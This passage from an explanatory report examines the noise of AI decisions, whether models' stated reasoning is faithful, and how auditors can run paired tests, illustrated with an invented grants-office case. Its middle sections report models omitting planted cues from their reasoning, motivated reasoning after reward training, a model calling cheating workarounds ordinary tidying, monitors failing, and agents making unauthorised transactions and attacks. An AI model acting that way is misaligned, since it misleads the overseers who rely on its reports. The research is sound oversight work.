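Patel and colleagues' statistical tests count every answer as a separate observation. Twenty answers from one model are closer to one opinion repeated twenty times, so the tests overstate the certainty of the smaller differences. The difference between 10 days and 90 days is so large that it hardly needs a test.

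### Low spread and right answers

The table also shows that the models differ from people in a systematic way, which low noise does not prevent. The models would allow longer traffic stops, longer waits for trial, longer detention and less spending on safety than people would. Patel and colleagues interpret this as a tilt towards the government and, more tentatively, towards corporations.

The study of retired judges claims that the models were more accurate than the judges, as well as more consistent. Nobody knows the correct sentence for an invented crime, so the study used the judges' average sentence as a benchmark. Every model came closer to that average than the judges did, and *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* concludes that models that beat even this minimal standard are closer to any plausible true answer.

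A model that is closer than the typical judge to the judges' average sentence is not necessarily more accurate. Suppose the judges' sentences average 8 years with a standard deviation of 3, and a model always says 10. The model is 2 years from the average, and the judges are typically 3 years from it. If the right sentence is 8 years, the model is more accurate. If the right sentence is 5 years, the model's mean squared error is 25, while the judges' is 18 (their variance of 9 plus their squared bias of 9). With these numbers, the judges do better whenever the right sentence is below 6.75 years. The models in the study may have been much closer to the judges' average, in which case they would be more accurate for a wider range of right sentences. That conclusion would still depend on the judges not all being wrong in the same direction.

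For yes-or-no decisions, the variance is about 0.2 for the people who judged the torn shirt and exactly 0 for a model that always refuses, but the model's consistency does not show good judgment. DiSorbo and colleagues also set the temperature to zero wherever they could, so their 1,000 requests to GPT-4o for each case mostly repeated the same calculation. The number of runs therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

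Researchers need cases with a known answer to test whether agreement goes with being right. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated clause in real contracts and asked readers to predict it. Laypeople were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59 percent of the time, and models 88 percent of the time. Models with different training kept giving the same answer under different prompts.

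People can't have agreed nearly as much. On a contract that half of the readers got right, two random readers are both right 25 percent of the time and choose the same wrong answer at most another 25 percent of the time, so they disagree at least half the time. On a contract that 88 percent got right, two random readers are both right about 77 percent of the time, so they disagree at most about 23 percent of the time.

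The models were nearly perfect when the hidden clause was commercially normal, but right only about 60 percent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. They still beat every group of people on the unusual deals. But if the models agree with one another as much on those deals as on others, a lawyer who consults four of them as a check will often get the same wrong answer from all four. An unusual contract resembles a case for an exception because the general pattern suggests one answer and the particular facts suggest another. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and one-third from the specific wording of the contract.

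### Where the steadiness ends

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, measured how much the decisions of people and models varied in business games. In one game, a seller in an auction sets a minimum price in each of sixty rounds and sees the profit after each. The researchers had each of three models play forty sellers, who were given the age, gender and field of study of real participants. Despite these different profiles, the models' minimum prices varied less than the people's, with a standard deviation of 8 to 12, compared with 23 for people, on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the models' prices correlated above 0.99 with those in the earlier run.

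This is apparently the study that Nanyang Technological University, where Choudhary works, publicised as showing sharp reactions to small changes. But the changes that moved the models' prices in these games were mostly large, such as an instruction to seek risk or thirty rounds of a real person's prices to learn from. With one bidder, GPT-4o set an average minimum price of 2. With more than four bidders, all three models settled between 20 and 26, while people kept raising their prices, to nearly 40 with ten bidders. GPT-4o's price therefore rose steeply with the first few bidders and then hardly changed, so an auditor who had tested only four and ten bidders would have thought that competition did not affect its prices.

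Models can also vary widely from run to run when the question doesn't constrain the answer. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) asked five models what a company should pay employees who had sued it for discrimination. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and ChatGPT 5's, in reasoning mode, from $8 million to $35 million. The study is small, with ten runs per version of the case and a single author at a high school, and the ranges may combine versions with a famous company and versions with an ordinary one. The result is still plausible, because most of the studies that found low noise asked for "yes" or "no", or for a number with a familiar scale. A model that is consistent about deadlines may be less consistent when a grants office lets it choose the size of a hardship payment.

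### Models of 2026

DiSorbo and colleagues revised their paper in April 2026, but the newest models they tested date from 2025, as do Katz and Zamir's. There is less evidence on later models, and it is less direct. Posner and Saran's comparison suggests that models were, if anything, becoming more formalist up to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Wodziński and colleagues included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but their main comparison pools these with older models, so it can't show whether the newest ones are the strictest. In Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas, most models tended to keep the moral rule but became somewhat more willing to break it when they had a reason to.

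*JusticeAxis* (2026), a benchmark of criminal cases published in October, places judgment between two failures, rigid rule application and ungrounded discretion. It scores models against references written by lawyers. It reports that the failures "divide by scale", which presumably means that small and large models go wrong in different ways. If so, an office can't tell from the older studies whether its own model will apply rules too rigidly or use discretion without grounds.

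All of these experiments ask the model to decide a short case. DiSorbo and colleagues warn that longer exchanges may give different results, and models that carry out whole tasks can be much less strict, as GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised transactions and GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside targets showed. One possible reason is that the rule is prominent in a short case, while in a long task it is one line among thousands and the goal comes up throughout. A model that refuses the woman's late form when a clerk asks about it could still pay her and forty others while clearing the backlog.

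## Whether stated reasons show what drove the decision

The reasons given for a decision may not be what drove it. GPT-4o refused to buy the $10.01 flour under three ethical theories and changed only its justification, and a clerk who waives a deadline to favour his old neighbour can truthfully write "hospital stay". If auditors could trust stated reasons, they would need far fewer tests, because they could use the reasons for one waiver to work out what the clerk or model would do with the next late form. Researchers have measured how often stated reasons match what moved a decision, in people since the 1970s and in models since about 2023.

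### What people say moved them

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed psychology experiments and argued that people often can't report accurately what influenced a judgment. In their account, people may explain a choice by naming a plausible cause, without consulting any memory of making it. These explanations are often right because the plausible cause is often the real one.

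In one of the experiments, volunteers did a learning task while receiving painful electric shocks. The experimenter then asked them to do it again, giving some a good reason (the research was important) and others a weak one (the experimenter was curious). Those given the weak reason learned better the second time and their skin reacted less, as if the shocks hurt less, but they did not report significantly less pain. In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions, and their opinions shifted toward what they had argued. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. A clerk who has grown more lenient over the year might likewise sincerely tell an auditor that he has always decided this way.

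On this account, the clerk will give the hospital letter as his reason whether or not it influenced his decision, because a hospital letter is the kind of thing that influences clerks. He arrives at his true and false reports by the same guesswork, so they will look alike in the file.

Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the experiments by Nisbett and his colleagues used the wrong statistical tests. A reanalysis of one experiment found that its subjects did know something about what had influenced them. The critics proposed asking when people have such knowledge, rather than whether they do. Nisbett and Wilson's partial answer was that reports are accurate when the influence is noticeable and a plausible cause. That fits the Israeli parole officials, nearly all of whom saw no link between the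 order of cases and the rulings.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people would defend a moral position they had never taken. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. Some of the statements were on a lightly glued slip that came off when the person turned the page, revealing the opposite statements next to the same ratings. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked each person to read out three answers, two of them reversed, and explain them.

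Participants noticed slightly less than half of the reversals. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing. Participants with extreme ratings noticed more often but still missed about a third of the reversals.

Three raters then read transcripts of the explanations and estimated each speaker's position. Their estimates correlated at 0.59 with the ratings on the untouched statements and at 0.71 with the false ratings on the reversed ones. The arguments for positions people had not taken therefore matched the form at least as well as the arguments for positions they had taken, and an auditor reading the transcripts would have had no sign of the reversals.

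The experiment shows that people can give reasons for a decision they didn't make, but not that they misreport the reasons for decisions they did make. A clerk who spent an hour on a file has more to remember than someone who ticked a box in a park. Participants also had good reason to believe a form they had just filled in. Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that half the Swedish population has no real opinions, and suggest that the results may partly show openness to the other side.

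The effect is not limited to moral questions. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first experiment of this kind, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and sometimes received the other photograph. They missed 87 percent of the swaps when they happened, and some justified their choice by features that only the face they had not chosen had. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) adds that people come to like the swapped-in option more, at least for a few seconds, though many questions about the effect remain open. If the preference lasted, Cushman's account of rationalization implies that the made-up reason would start to predict later decisions.

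### Planting a cue

To test whether a model's stated reasons show what drove its answer, researchers plant a cue and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on twelve open models. He recorded each model's answers to 498 multiple-choice questions, then asked the questions again with a cue pointing to a particular wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes it. If the model switched to that answer, he counted the cue as the cause and had another model check whether the written reasoning mentioned the cue. Researchers call this reasoning the chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reports what changed the answer.

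By Young's account, Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that biasing cues in a prompt, such as an answer attributed to an authority, swayed models whose explanations never mentioned them. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied this test to models trained to reason at length. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25 percent of the answers that the cue had changed, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Young also reports that when training rewarded a model for answers it could reach through the cues, the model used them more but acknowledged them less than 2 percent of the time.

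In early 2025, how often a model named a cue already depended on the type of cue. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), when R1 switched its answer, it named the cue 59 percent of the time for one type of cue and never for another. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model, named the cue at most 7 percent of the time for any of the seven types.

The newer models Young tested did better, and his cues were also blunter. The table gives his results for five cues, counted in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the cue. The other first searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

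| Cue | Answers switched | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's data tags | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
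| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Young concludes that models tend to leave out social pressure and disclose cues that involve breaking rules. That pattern appears only in Sonnet 4's column, where the professor's view is the second-least acknowledged cue. Under the other method it is the most acknowledged, probably because the models often mentioned the professor's view and then wrote what looked like their own derivation of the same answer. The stricter count seems better for auditing exceptions. If a memo notes that the applicant is a neighbour but bases the waiver on her hospital letter, the stated reason may be a rationalization, and the memo would still pass a word search.

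Falsely telling a model that it had chosen an answer earlier resembles the clipboard trick. The models accepted the false history far less often than people did, switching in about 11 percent of runs (650 of 5,976), though unlike the moral statements, these questions had right answers. When the models switched, the reasons they gave usually didn't mention the supposed earlier answer, by Sonnet 4's count.

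Some of those switches may have happened by chance. When Young moved the wrong answer to the top of the list without adding any text, only 186 answers switched. If chance alone produced that many switches in every test, the earlier-answer cue did not influence 186 of the 650 answers, and excluding them would raise its acknowledgement rate from 35.5 to about 50 percent. The same correction would raise the rate for the stolen answer key only from 79 to 84 percent, so the two cues would still differ.

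Acknowledgment rates also varied by model, from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted almost none of the difference. A model's average is a poor guide to its rate on any single cue. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, acknowledged the grader cue in 96 percent of cases and the professor cue in 24 percent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent in Young's test, compared with 39 percent in Anthropic's earlier one. Young attributes the gap to his more explicit cues, possible updates to the model and a more generous judge.

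An applicant normally sees only the final answer, which disclosed much less than the reasoning did. Young searched for telltale words and found them in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning and 28.6 percent of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Young describes this as the models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that an answer to a multiple-choice question is short and has little room to explain how it was reached. Either way, the woman with the hospital letter could receive a refusal that omits something recorded in the office's logs.

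Young reports that Arcuschin and colleagues found in 2025 that models' reasoning was often unfaithful on ordinary prompts too, not only in artificial tests with planted cues. The split appeal cases suggest the same, since a chance difference between runs decided which of two plausible analyses a model wrote.

### Cues that arrive with the paperwork

In an office, an improper influence is more likely to come from the documents that the software retrieves than from a line about a Stanford professor. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested this kind of influence on fifteen open models. They asked questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and let the model learn which side the user preferred. The preference appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as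 an e-mail search. The model either read it in a plain summary or had to infer it from raw material, such as the e-mails themselves.

They counted how often the answer took the preferred side and how often the reasoning then recorded a decision to tailor the answer. The share of answers that follow the preference without any record is

unrecorded = followed × (1 − recorded)

If a model follows the preference half the time and records this in 80 percent of those cases, 10 percent of all its answers are tailored with no record. If it records this in only 30 percent of them, the share is 35 percent.

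All fifteen models acknowledged in their reasoning that they were tailoring to a preference less often when it came from a tool, or when they had to infer it, than when it came from the user. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this gap by at most 7 points. Instructing them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models, but in one family this was mainly because the reasoning became less open about the user's message.

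The cue probably didn't influence some of these answers, so there was no influence to report. The cues favoured each question's two sides equally, so a model that ignored the cue would often choose the favoured side by chance. The models chose it in 43 to 58 percent of cases, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues reduced the problem by keeping only questions on which the model took no firm side without a cue, but their measure doesn't test whether the cue caused the answer. If tool results influenced the models less than users' messages did, that would explain part of the 77-point gap, but it would not easily explain all of it.

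For the grants office, this suggests that the most worrying influences are the least likely to appear in the model's stated reasons. If the software retrieves an old e-mail in which the head of the office complains about late applicants, the model may refuse more of them and cite only the deadline.

### Reasons that follow a reward

Training can also distort a model's reasoning. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make highly scored answers more likely. In one setting, they rewarded it for recommending a smaller payment now over a larger one later. They then gave the trained model a list of principles instructing it to favour the later payment.

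As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and wrote more strained arguments that it was following them. This happened in all five settings, including one that rewarded compliance with harmful requests. Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, a term they take from Kunda, and distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning. The written reasoning could accurately record how the model reached its answer and still mislead a reader, because the model was reasoning towards a fixed conclusion.

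A second copy of the original small model then checked whether answers obeyed the principles. In a growing number of cases, it caught the violation when it saw only the answer but approved the answer when it also saw the reasoning. A more capable model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, was misled by the reasoning on only 0 to 2 of about 60 examples. It had also scored how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5, and its scores were within one point of a human rater's on 46 of 50 examples.

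The prompt in the main experiment may have encouraged the behaviour, since it asked the model what it thought was right before the model went through the principles. With a more ordinary prompt, the trend usually persisted but was less smooth. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones. Still, a similar situation could arise in an office. Suppose a supplier trains a model on customer satisfaction and the office later tells it to enforce the deadline. The model may argue that the handbook allows its waivers, and a cheap automatic checker may do worse if it reads those arguments.

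### Monitoring written reasoning in late 2026

OpenAI publishes the most detailed tests of whether a monitor can tell from a current commercial model's reasoning how the model reached its answer. The monitor, a second model, reads the reasoning and judges, for example, whether a planted hint influenced the answer. Its score is the share of influenced answers it catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

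In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored substantially lower than earlier models. Most of the drop came from shorter reasoning, which was sometimes empty. When Astra wrote at length, most of the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol closed.

Two tests were exceptions. One used health questions with a patient's opinion as the cue. The cue shifted Astra's answers, while the reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". But Astra's final answers mentioned the cue more often than Sol's did. An auditor would therefore find that disclosure had worsened if they read only the reasoning, but improved if they read only the final answers.

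OpenAI also found that Astra used milder wording than Sol in coding tasks that the models could complete only by cheating. Astra often described the workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol tended to describe it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI says this is consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning, but does not consider it proof of deliberate concealment.

When OpenAI switched its reasoning off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models. Deciding whether to make an exception for one late form takes little thought, so a model like this might decide before it writes any reasoning. In that case, the written reasoning may be an explanation added afterwards.

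OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitors, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. It also says that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning. The longer report says OpenAI expects to lose much of its confidence in its current monitors if later models continue the trend.

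Whether stated reasons will show what drove a decision also depends on how companies build models. Astra uses looped Transformers, which can run the same layers of calculation several times before producing a word and so do more work that never appears as text. OpenAI is quite confident that this design did not cause Astra's greater control over its own reasoning. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard because others might go further. OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that, according to Gizmodo, called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" check.

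### Looking inside the model

An auditor with a model's weights can record every number the model computes while deciding a case. She can also change some of those numbers, rerun the same case and see whether the decision changes. Nobody can run this test on a clerk, because the clerk would have to decide the same case again with one thought removed.

Researchers have already found evidence in models' internal activity that is missing from their written reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research which found that some models settle on an answer early and go on writing reasoning as if they were still deciding. Anthropic similarly found internal signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognised tests when its text didn't mention them.

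Researchers have also tried to make models more open about what influenced their answers by changing their internal activity. They find the pattern of activity that separates reasoning that acknowledges a cue from reasoning that doesn't, and add that pattern while the model works. But *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) points out that more acknowledgement need not mean more faithfulness, because the cue often played no part in the answer. A model pushed to credit the professor every time would sometimes give a false reason. In the study, adding the pattern had a small and mixed effect on how often models used a cue without saying so. Gemma-3 12B improved on all four cues, while two smaller models got worse on at least one.

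Internal signals therefore can't yet replace a causal test. Finding a trace of the neighbour's name inside the model shows that the information was present, but not that it decided the case. To show that it did, the auditor has to know which trace to look for, alter it, and see the verdict change. She also needs access to the model's weights, which companies that sell models through an API generally don't release. For many questions, she can instead remove the neighbour's name from the file and ask the model again.

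### Can an auditor predict what goes unmentioned?

The studies don't allow a direct comparison of rates, because Hall and colleagues measured whether people would defend a choice they hadn't made, while the planted-cue tests measure whether a model reports a cue that influenced it. Still, both people and models seem to omit influences in regular ways. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people leave out causes that are hard to notice or seem implausible. Gema and colleagues found what looks like a similar pattern in all fifteen models they studied. When the models followed a preference, they recorded it less often if they had to infer it than if it was stated. But by Sonnet 4's count, the models also usually left out the false claim about an earlier answer, which was easy to see.

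A model's omissions are easier to measure than a person's. An auditor can plant the same cue in a thousand files and measure how often the model's reasoning acknowledges it, whereas a clerk would soon notice the repetition. She can then estimate how likely it is that the cue drove a decision when the reasoning doesn't mention it. Suppose a cue drives 10 percent of a model's decisions, and the model never mentions it in the others. If the model acknowledges the cue in 79.4 percent of the decisions it drives, a file that doesn't mention the cue has a 2.2 percent chance of having been decided by it. If the model acknowledges it in only 35.5 percent, the chance is 6.7 percent, and the auditor has learned rather little from reading the reasoning.

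The rate applies only to one model, one cue and one way of delivering it. Qwen's figures of 96 and 24 percent came from the same model on the same questions. Across models, an auditor can predict the direction of some differences, such as less disclosure when the cue comes from a tool, but not their size. A model's rationalization is thus more systematic than a person's in that she can measure it and expect the result to hold until the next update, but there is no general rule yet for predicting what a new model will leave out.

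An auditor can also measure only the effects of cues she thinks to plant. If the model waives the deadline for file numbers that end in 7, the reasons it gives will probably be about hospital letters, and she will probably be testing for favouritism towards neighbours, so she is likely to miss the effect of the file number.

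## How to run paired tests and noise audits on language models

Economists were planting cues to study hiring long before anyone tested language models this way. An employer who rejects an applicant because she is Black won't record that reason. Comparing the people he hired with those he rejected reveals little about his reasons, because he saw things about them that the researcher didn't. So researchers began to invent applicants. In the early audits, they trained pairs of people, one white and one from a minority, and sent both to the same employer.

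*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) describes three problems with tests that used pairs of people. Two people never match in everything but race. The people in the pairs also knew the study's purpose and could unintentionally act in ways that produced the result they expected. And pairs were so expensive that researchers used only a few, so one badly matched pair could decide the outcome.

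### Invented applicants

A correspondence test avoids these problems by sending written applications instead of people. In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually with four invented résumés, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly gave one strong and one weak résumé names like Lakisha Washington, and gave the other two names like Emily Walsh. In the version published in 2004, employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45 percent of those with Black-sounding names. The gap was about as large as the benefit of eight more years of experience.

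They also tested whether the names signaled race by asking people in public places in Chicago to guess the applicant's race. Maurice and Jerome are common names among Black Americans, but many people didn't identify them as Black names, so the researchers dropped them.

Their count by advertisement comes closest to a paired test. Of 1,323 employers, 1,166 treated the two kinds of name equally, but 1,103 of those called nobody. Of the other 157, 111 favoured the white-sounding names and 46 favoured the others. Likewise, when an office refuses nearly every late form, all the evidence about favouritism is in the few pairs that get different decisions.

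The 46 employers probably didn't all prefer Black applicants. Some will have preferred a particular résumé, since the four had to differ to keep the employer from noticing the test. Random assignment of names averages out these differences over 1,300 advertisements, but it can't show why any one employer called a given applicant.

In *Systemic Discrimination among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US firms to identify individual companies that discriminate. They applied to up to 125 jobs per firm, with four pairs of applications for each job. Overall, about 24 percent of applications received a reply within 30 days, and distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

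Even 1,000 applications were barely enough to judge a single firm. With 500 for each kind of name, chance alone would typically produce a gap in reply rates of about 2.7 percentage points in either direction (the standard error, if replies were independent), which is more than the average effect. Kline and colleagues therefore analysed all the firms together and flagged 23 as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly flag at most about one of the 23.

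The average gender gap was almost zero, but the gap varied between firms with a standard deviation of 2.7 points after allowing for chance. Some firms favoured men and others favoured women, so their gaps nearly cancelled out in the average.

### Running the "what if" question

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018), which Mullainathan later wrote with Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig and Cass Sunstein, argues that an algorithm can make discrimination easier to prove, even if its mathematics is opaque. If a court asks a manager whether he would have hired the same woman had she been white, his answer is weak evidence, because he may lie and, even if honest, cannot make the decision again. An investigator can change an algorithm's input, rerun it and see whether the decision changes. The paper adds that this requires laws that make organisations keep the data and software and open them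 to inspection.

They were mostly discussing programs that predict one thing, such as a salesperson's future sales, from a defined set of data. With a language model, the investigator learns the answer only for one wording of one file under one set of instructions. She also has to test what the model does rather than ask it what it would have done, since its account is no better evidence than the manager's.

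Noise audits were also first run on people. A customer of a financial services firm accidentally sent the same application to two offices, got very different quotes and took the business elsewhere. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016), the magazine article that preceded the book, describes giving the same files to different professionals at two firms, about 70 at one and 50 at the other. Managers wrote realistic files, and each professional spent about half a day evaluating two to four of them. The judgments of two randomly chosen colleagues differed by 48 percent of their average at the first firm and by 60 percent at the second, where executives had expected 5 to 10 percent. People with five or more years in the job disagreed about as much as everyone else.

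All the participants worked on the same day, so they couldn't tell each other about the study beforehand, and none of them knew it was about consistency. An audit of a model needs equivalent precautions. The auditor starts a new conversation for each file, finishes before the provider can update the model, and makes sure nothing in the files looks like a test.

### Preparing the files

The office's closed files are the best source of cases, and the auditor should draw them at random. Because a random draw may contain few close calls, she adds a second batch of hard cases and reports its results separately. She then records the dated model version, the temperature, the full instructions and any documents the software adds, and keeps them constant throughout the audit. These settings must match the office's own, since testing at a temperature of zero to get tidier results would audit a different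 system from one the office runs at 1.

Next she writes the variants, each of which changes one detail that should not affect the decision. Whether a detail should matter depends on the case. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) varied facts about defendants in Chinese criminal cases, including their occupation, but left out crimes for which the law makes the detail relevant. It gives bribery as an example, since an official who takes bribes is in a different position from a farmer. People who don't know the purpose of the audit should read both versions of each file and say whether the facts differ and whether they noticed the changed detail.

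Two further variants help her interpret the results. One is a placebo, such as swapping one ordinary name for another of the same kind, which shows how a change of name alone affects the decision. The other is a change that should matter, such as removing the hospital letter. Without this second variant, a model that refuses everyone would look fair, because it never changes its decision when the neighbour becomes a stranger.

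*Noise-Response Calibration* (Khomiakov and Frellsen, 2026) turns the idea into a graded test. Khomiakov and Frellsen corrupt the input in steps, run the model five times at each step and fit a line to its accuracy. The model passes if accuracy falls significantly as the input gets worse. GPT-5-mini passed on all four sets of texts, but on only 49 of 138 classification tasks with tables of numbers. A model that does equally well when the numbers are corrupted may not be using them. It may also have had little accuracy to lose, since GPT-5-mini tended to be less accurate on the tasks where it failed the test. For the grants office, the auditor could garble the hospital letter in steps. If the model still grants waivers at the same rate when the letter is unreadable, the letter isn't what produces the waivers. Khomiakov and Frellsen warn that a pass covers only the kinds of corruption tested.

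Half of the prompts should also list "grant" first, and half should list "refuse" first. A fuller design would cross option order with question wording, as Huang did. The auditor should shuffle the order in which she submits the files. If she runs every neighbour on Monday and every stranger on Tuesday, the effect of a model update on Monday night will look like favouritism.

Finally, she runs each combination of file, model and instructions several times, and records replies with no verdict as a separate outcome. In *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text* (2024), Llama 3 refused to answer most of the questions about sexual orientation, and almost all of its bias scores on that subject were exactly zero, which could be mistaken for fairness.

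A design with 200 cases in two versions, three sets of instructions, four models and ten runs requires 48,000 decisions. Kahneman's professionals judged four files in half a day, and at that pace one person would need 6,000 working days.

### What stands in for the official

A noise audit of people compares officials. In an audit of language models, what counts as a decider depends on what the auditor wants to know. If a city hasn't yet chosen a supplier, she treats each model as a decider. If its housing and finance departments use the same model with different instructions, she treats each prompt template as a decider. If one office uses one model and one template, she can measure only occasion noise, the variation between repeated runs on the same case.

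Ng, Reese and Zeneli (2025), in *A Noise Audit of LLM Reasoning in Legal Decisions*, gave two models 40 US Supreme Court cases, each 20 times, and asked whether the first party should win. One model gave the same answer to a case every time. The other gave its most common answer in 98.5 percent of runs on average. The models agreed with the court in 47.5 and 45 percent of cases. By the dataset's labels, the first party had won 28 of the 40, so always siding with the first party would have scored 70 percent. The study was a small hackathon project, but as with Claude 3.5 on the split appeal cases, high consistency came with near-chance agreement with the court.

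To separate the variance between models from the variance between runs of the same model, suppose three models each decide the same late form ten times and grant it 9, 7 and 2 times. If p is the share of runs in which a model grants the form, the variance within its runs is p(1 − p), as for the fingerprint examiners. The three variances are 0.09, 0.21 and 0.16, which average 0.153. Estimates from ten runs are slightly too low on average, and multiplying by 10/9 corrects this to 0.170.

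The models' shares are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and their variance is 0.13 (dividing by two instead of three, because these models are a sample of those the city might buy). But the shares would differ a little even if the models were identical, since each is based on only ten runs. Chance contributes 0.170 ÷ 10 = 0.017 to that variance, so the variance between models is 0.113. Adding the run variance of 0.170 gives a total of 0.283, and the choice of model accounts for 40 percent of it.

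With many files, the auditor can split between-model noise into level noise and pattern noise, as in the example of the three officials.

Testing several models is useful even to an office that has already bought one. If they all favour neighbours, the cause is probably in the files or the instructions, and changing supplier won't help.

### Thirty flips one way and twelve the other

Suppose the auditor takes 200 late forms and makes two versions of each that differ in one sentence. The applicant mentions living next door to the head of the office in one version and next door to a bakery in the other. The model decides each version once.

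| | Stranger granted | Stranger refused |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour granted | 50 | 30 |
| Neighbour refused | 12 | 108 |

The verdict differs in 42 of the 200 pairs, or 21 percent. In 30 of them only the neighbour gets an exception, and in 12 only the stranger does. Overall, the model grants exceptions to 80 neighbours and 62 strangers, a net difference of 18 in 200, or 9 percentage points.

McNemar's test asks whether 30 against 12 could be chance. If the neighbour made no difference, each of the 42 flips would be as likely to go one way as the other, like 42 tosses of a coin. The test statistic is

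(30 − 12)² ÷ (30 + 12) = 324 ÷ 42 = 7.7

A statistic above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 percent level, and a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a hundred audits. The true shift is probably between 3 and 15 points. The formula doesn't use the 158 pairs that agree. The same formula gives 26.9 for Bertrand and Mullainathan's 111 and 46 employers.

Suppose the auditor resubmits the stranger versions unchanged, and 32 of the 200 verdicts flip, 17 one way and 15 the other. The noise floor is then 16 percent, and most of the 42 flips in the paired test would have happened without any neighbour. It would therefore be a mistake to report that knowing the head of the office changes a fifth of the decisions.

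Flips caused by chance are even because two identical runs are interchangeable. If the model grants a file with probability p, the chance of a grant followed by a refusal is p(1 − p), and the chance of a refusal followed by a grant is (1 − p)p, which is the same number. Now suppose that the neighbour raises the chance from p to q. Then:

flips toward an exception = (1 − p) × q

flips away = p × (1 − q)

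The net shift is the rate of flips toward the exception minus the rate of flips away from it. It equals q − p, the amount by which the neighbour raised the chance of an exception. The net shift therefore measures the effect of the detail however noisy the model is, while the flip rate mixes the effect with the noise. On a file that the model grants half the time, a neighbour who raises the chance to 70 percent produces flips toward the exception in 35 percent of pairs and away from it in 15 percent. The total of 50 percent equals the noise floor for such a file, so an auditor who compared only flip rates would conclude that the neighbour had no effect.

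One-sided flips therefore indicate bias, provided the detail really is irrelevant. Evenly split flips usually indicate noise, unless their rate is well above the noise floor. If the 42 flips had split 21 to 21 and unchanged files flipped only 5 percent of the time, the neighbour detail would be helping some applicants and hurting others, as gender did across the firms that Kline and colleagues studied. The auditor would then need to sort the files, perhaps by type of excuse, to see which applicants gain.

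The arithmetic is for 200 independent cases. If she made them by putting ten names into each of 20 stories, her effective sample size is closer to 20. And if she tests 20 irrelevant details at the 5 percent level, she should expect about one to look significant by chance.

### What recent audits found

Hu and colleagues ran one of the largest paired tests. They made 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments by varying 65 facts that should not affect the sentence. The facts included the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial. They tested 16 models, mostly small or medium-sized ones without extended reasoning.

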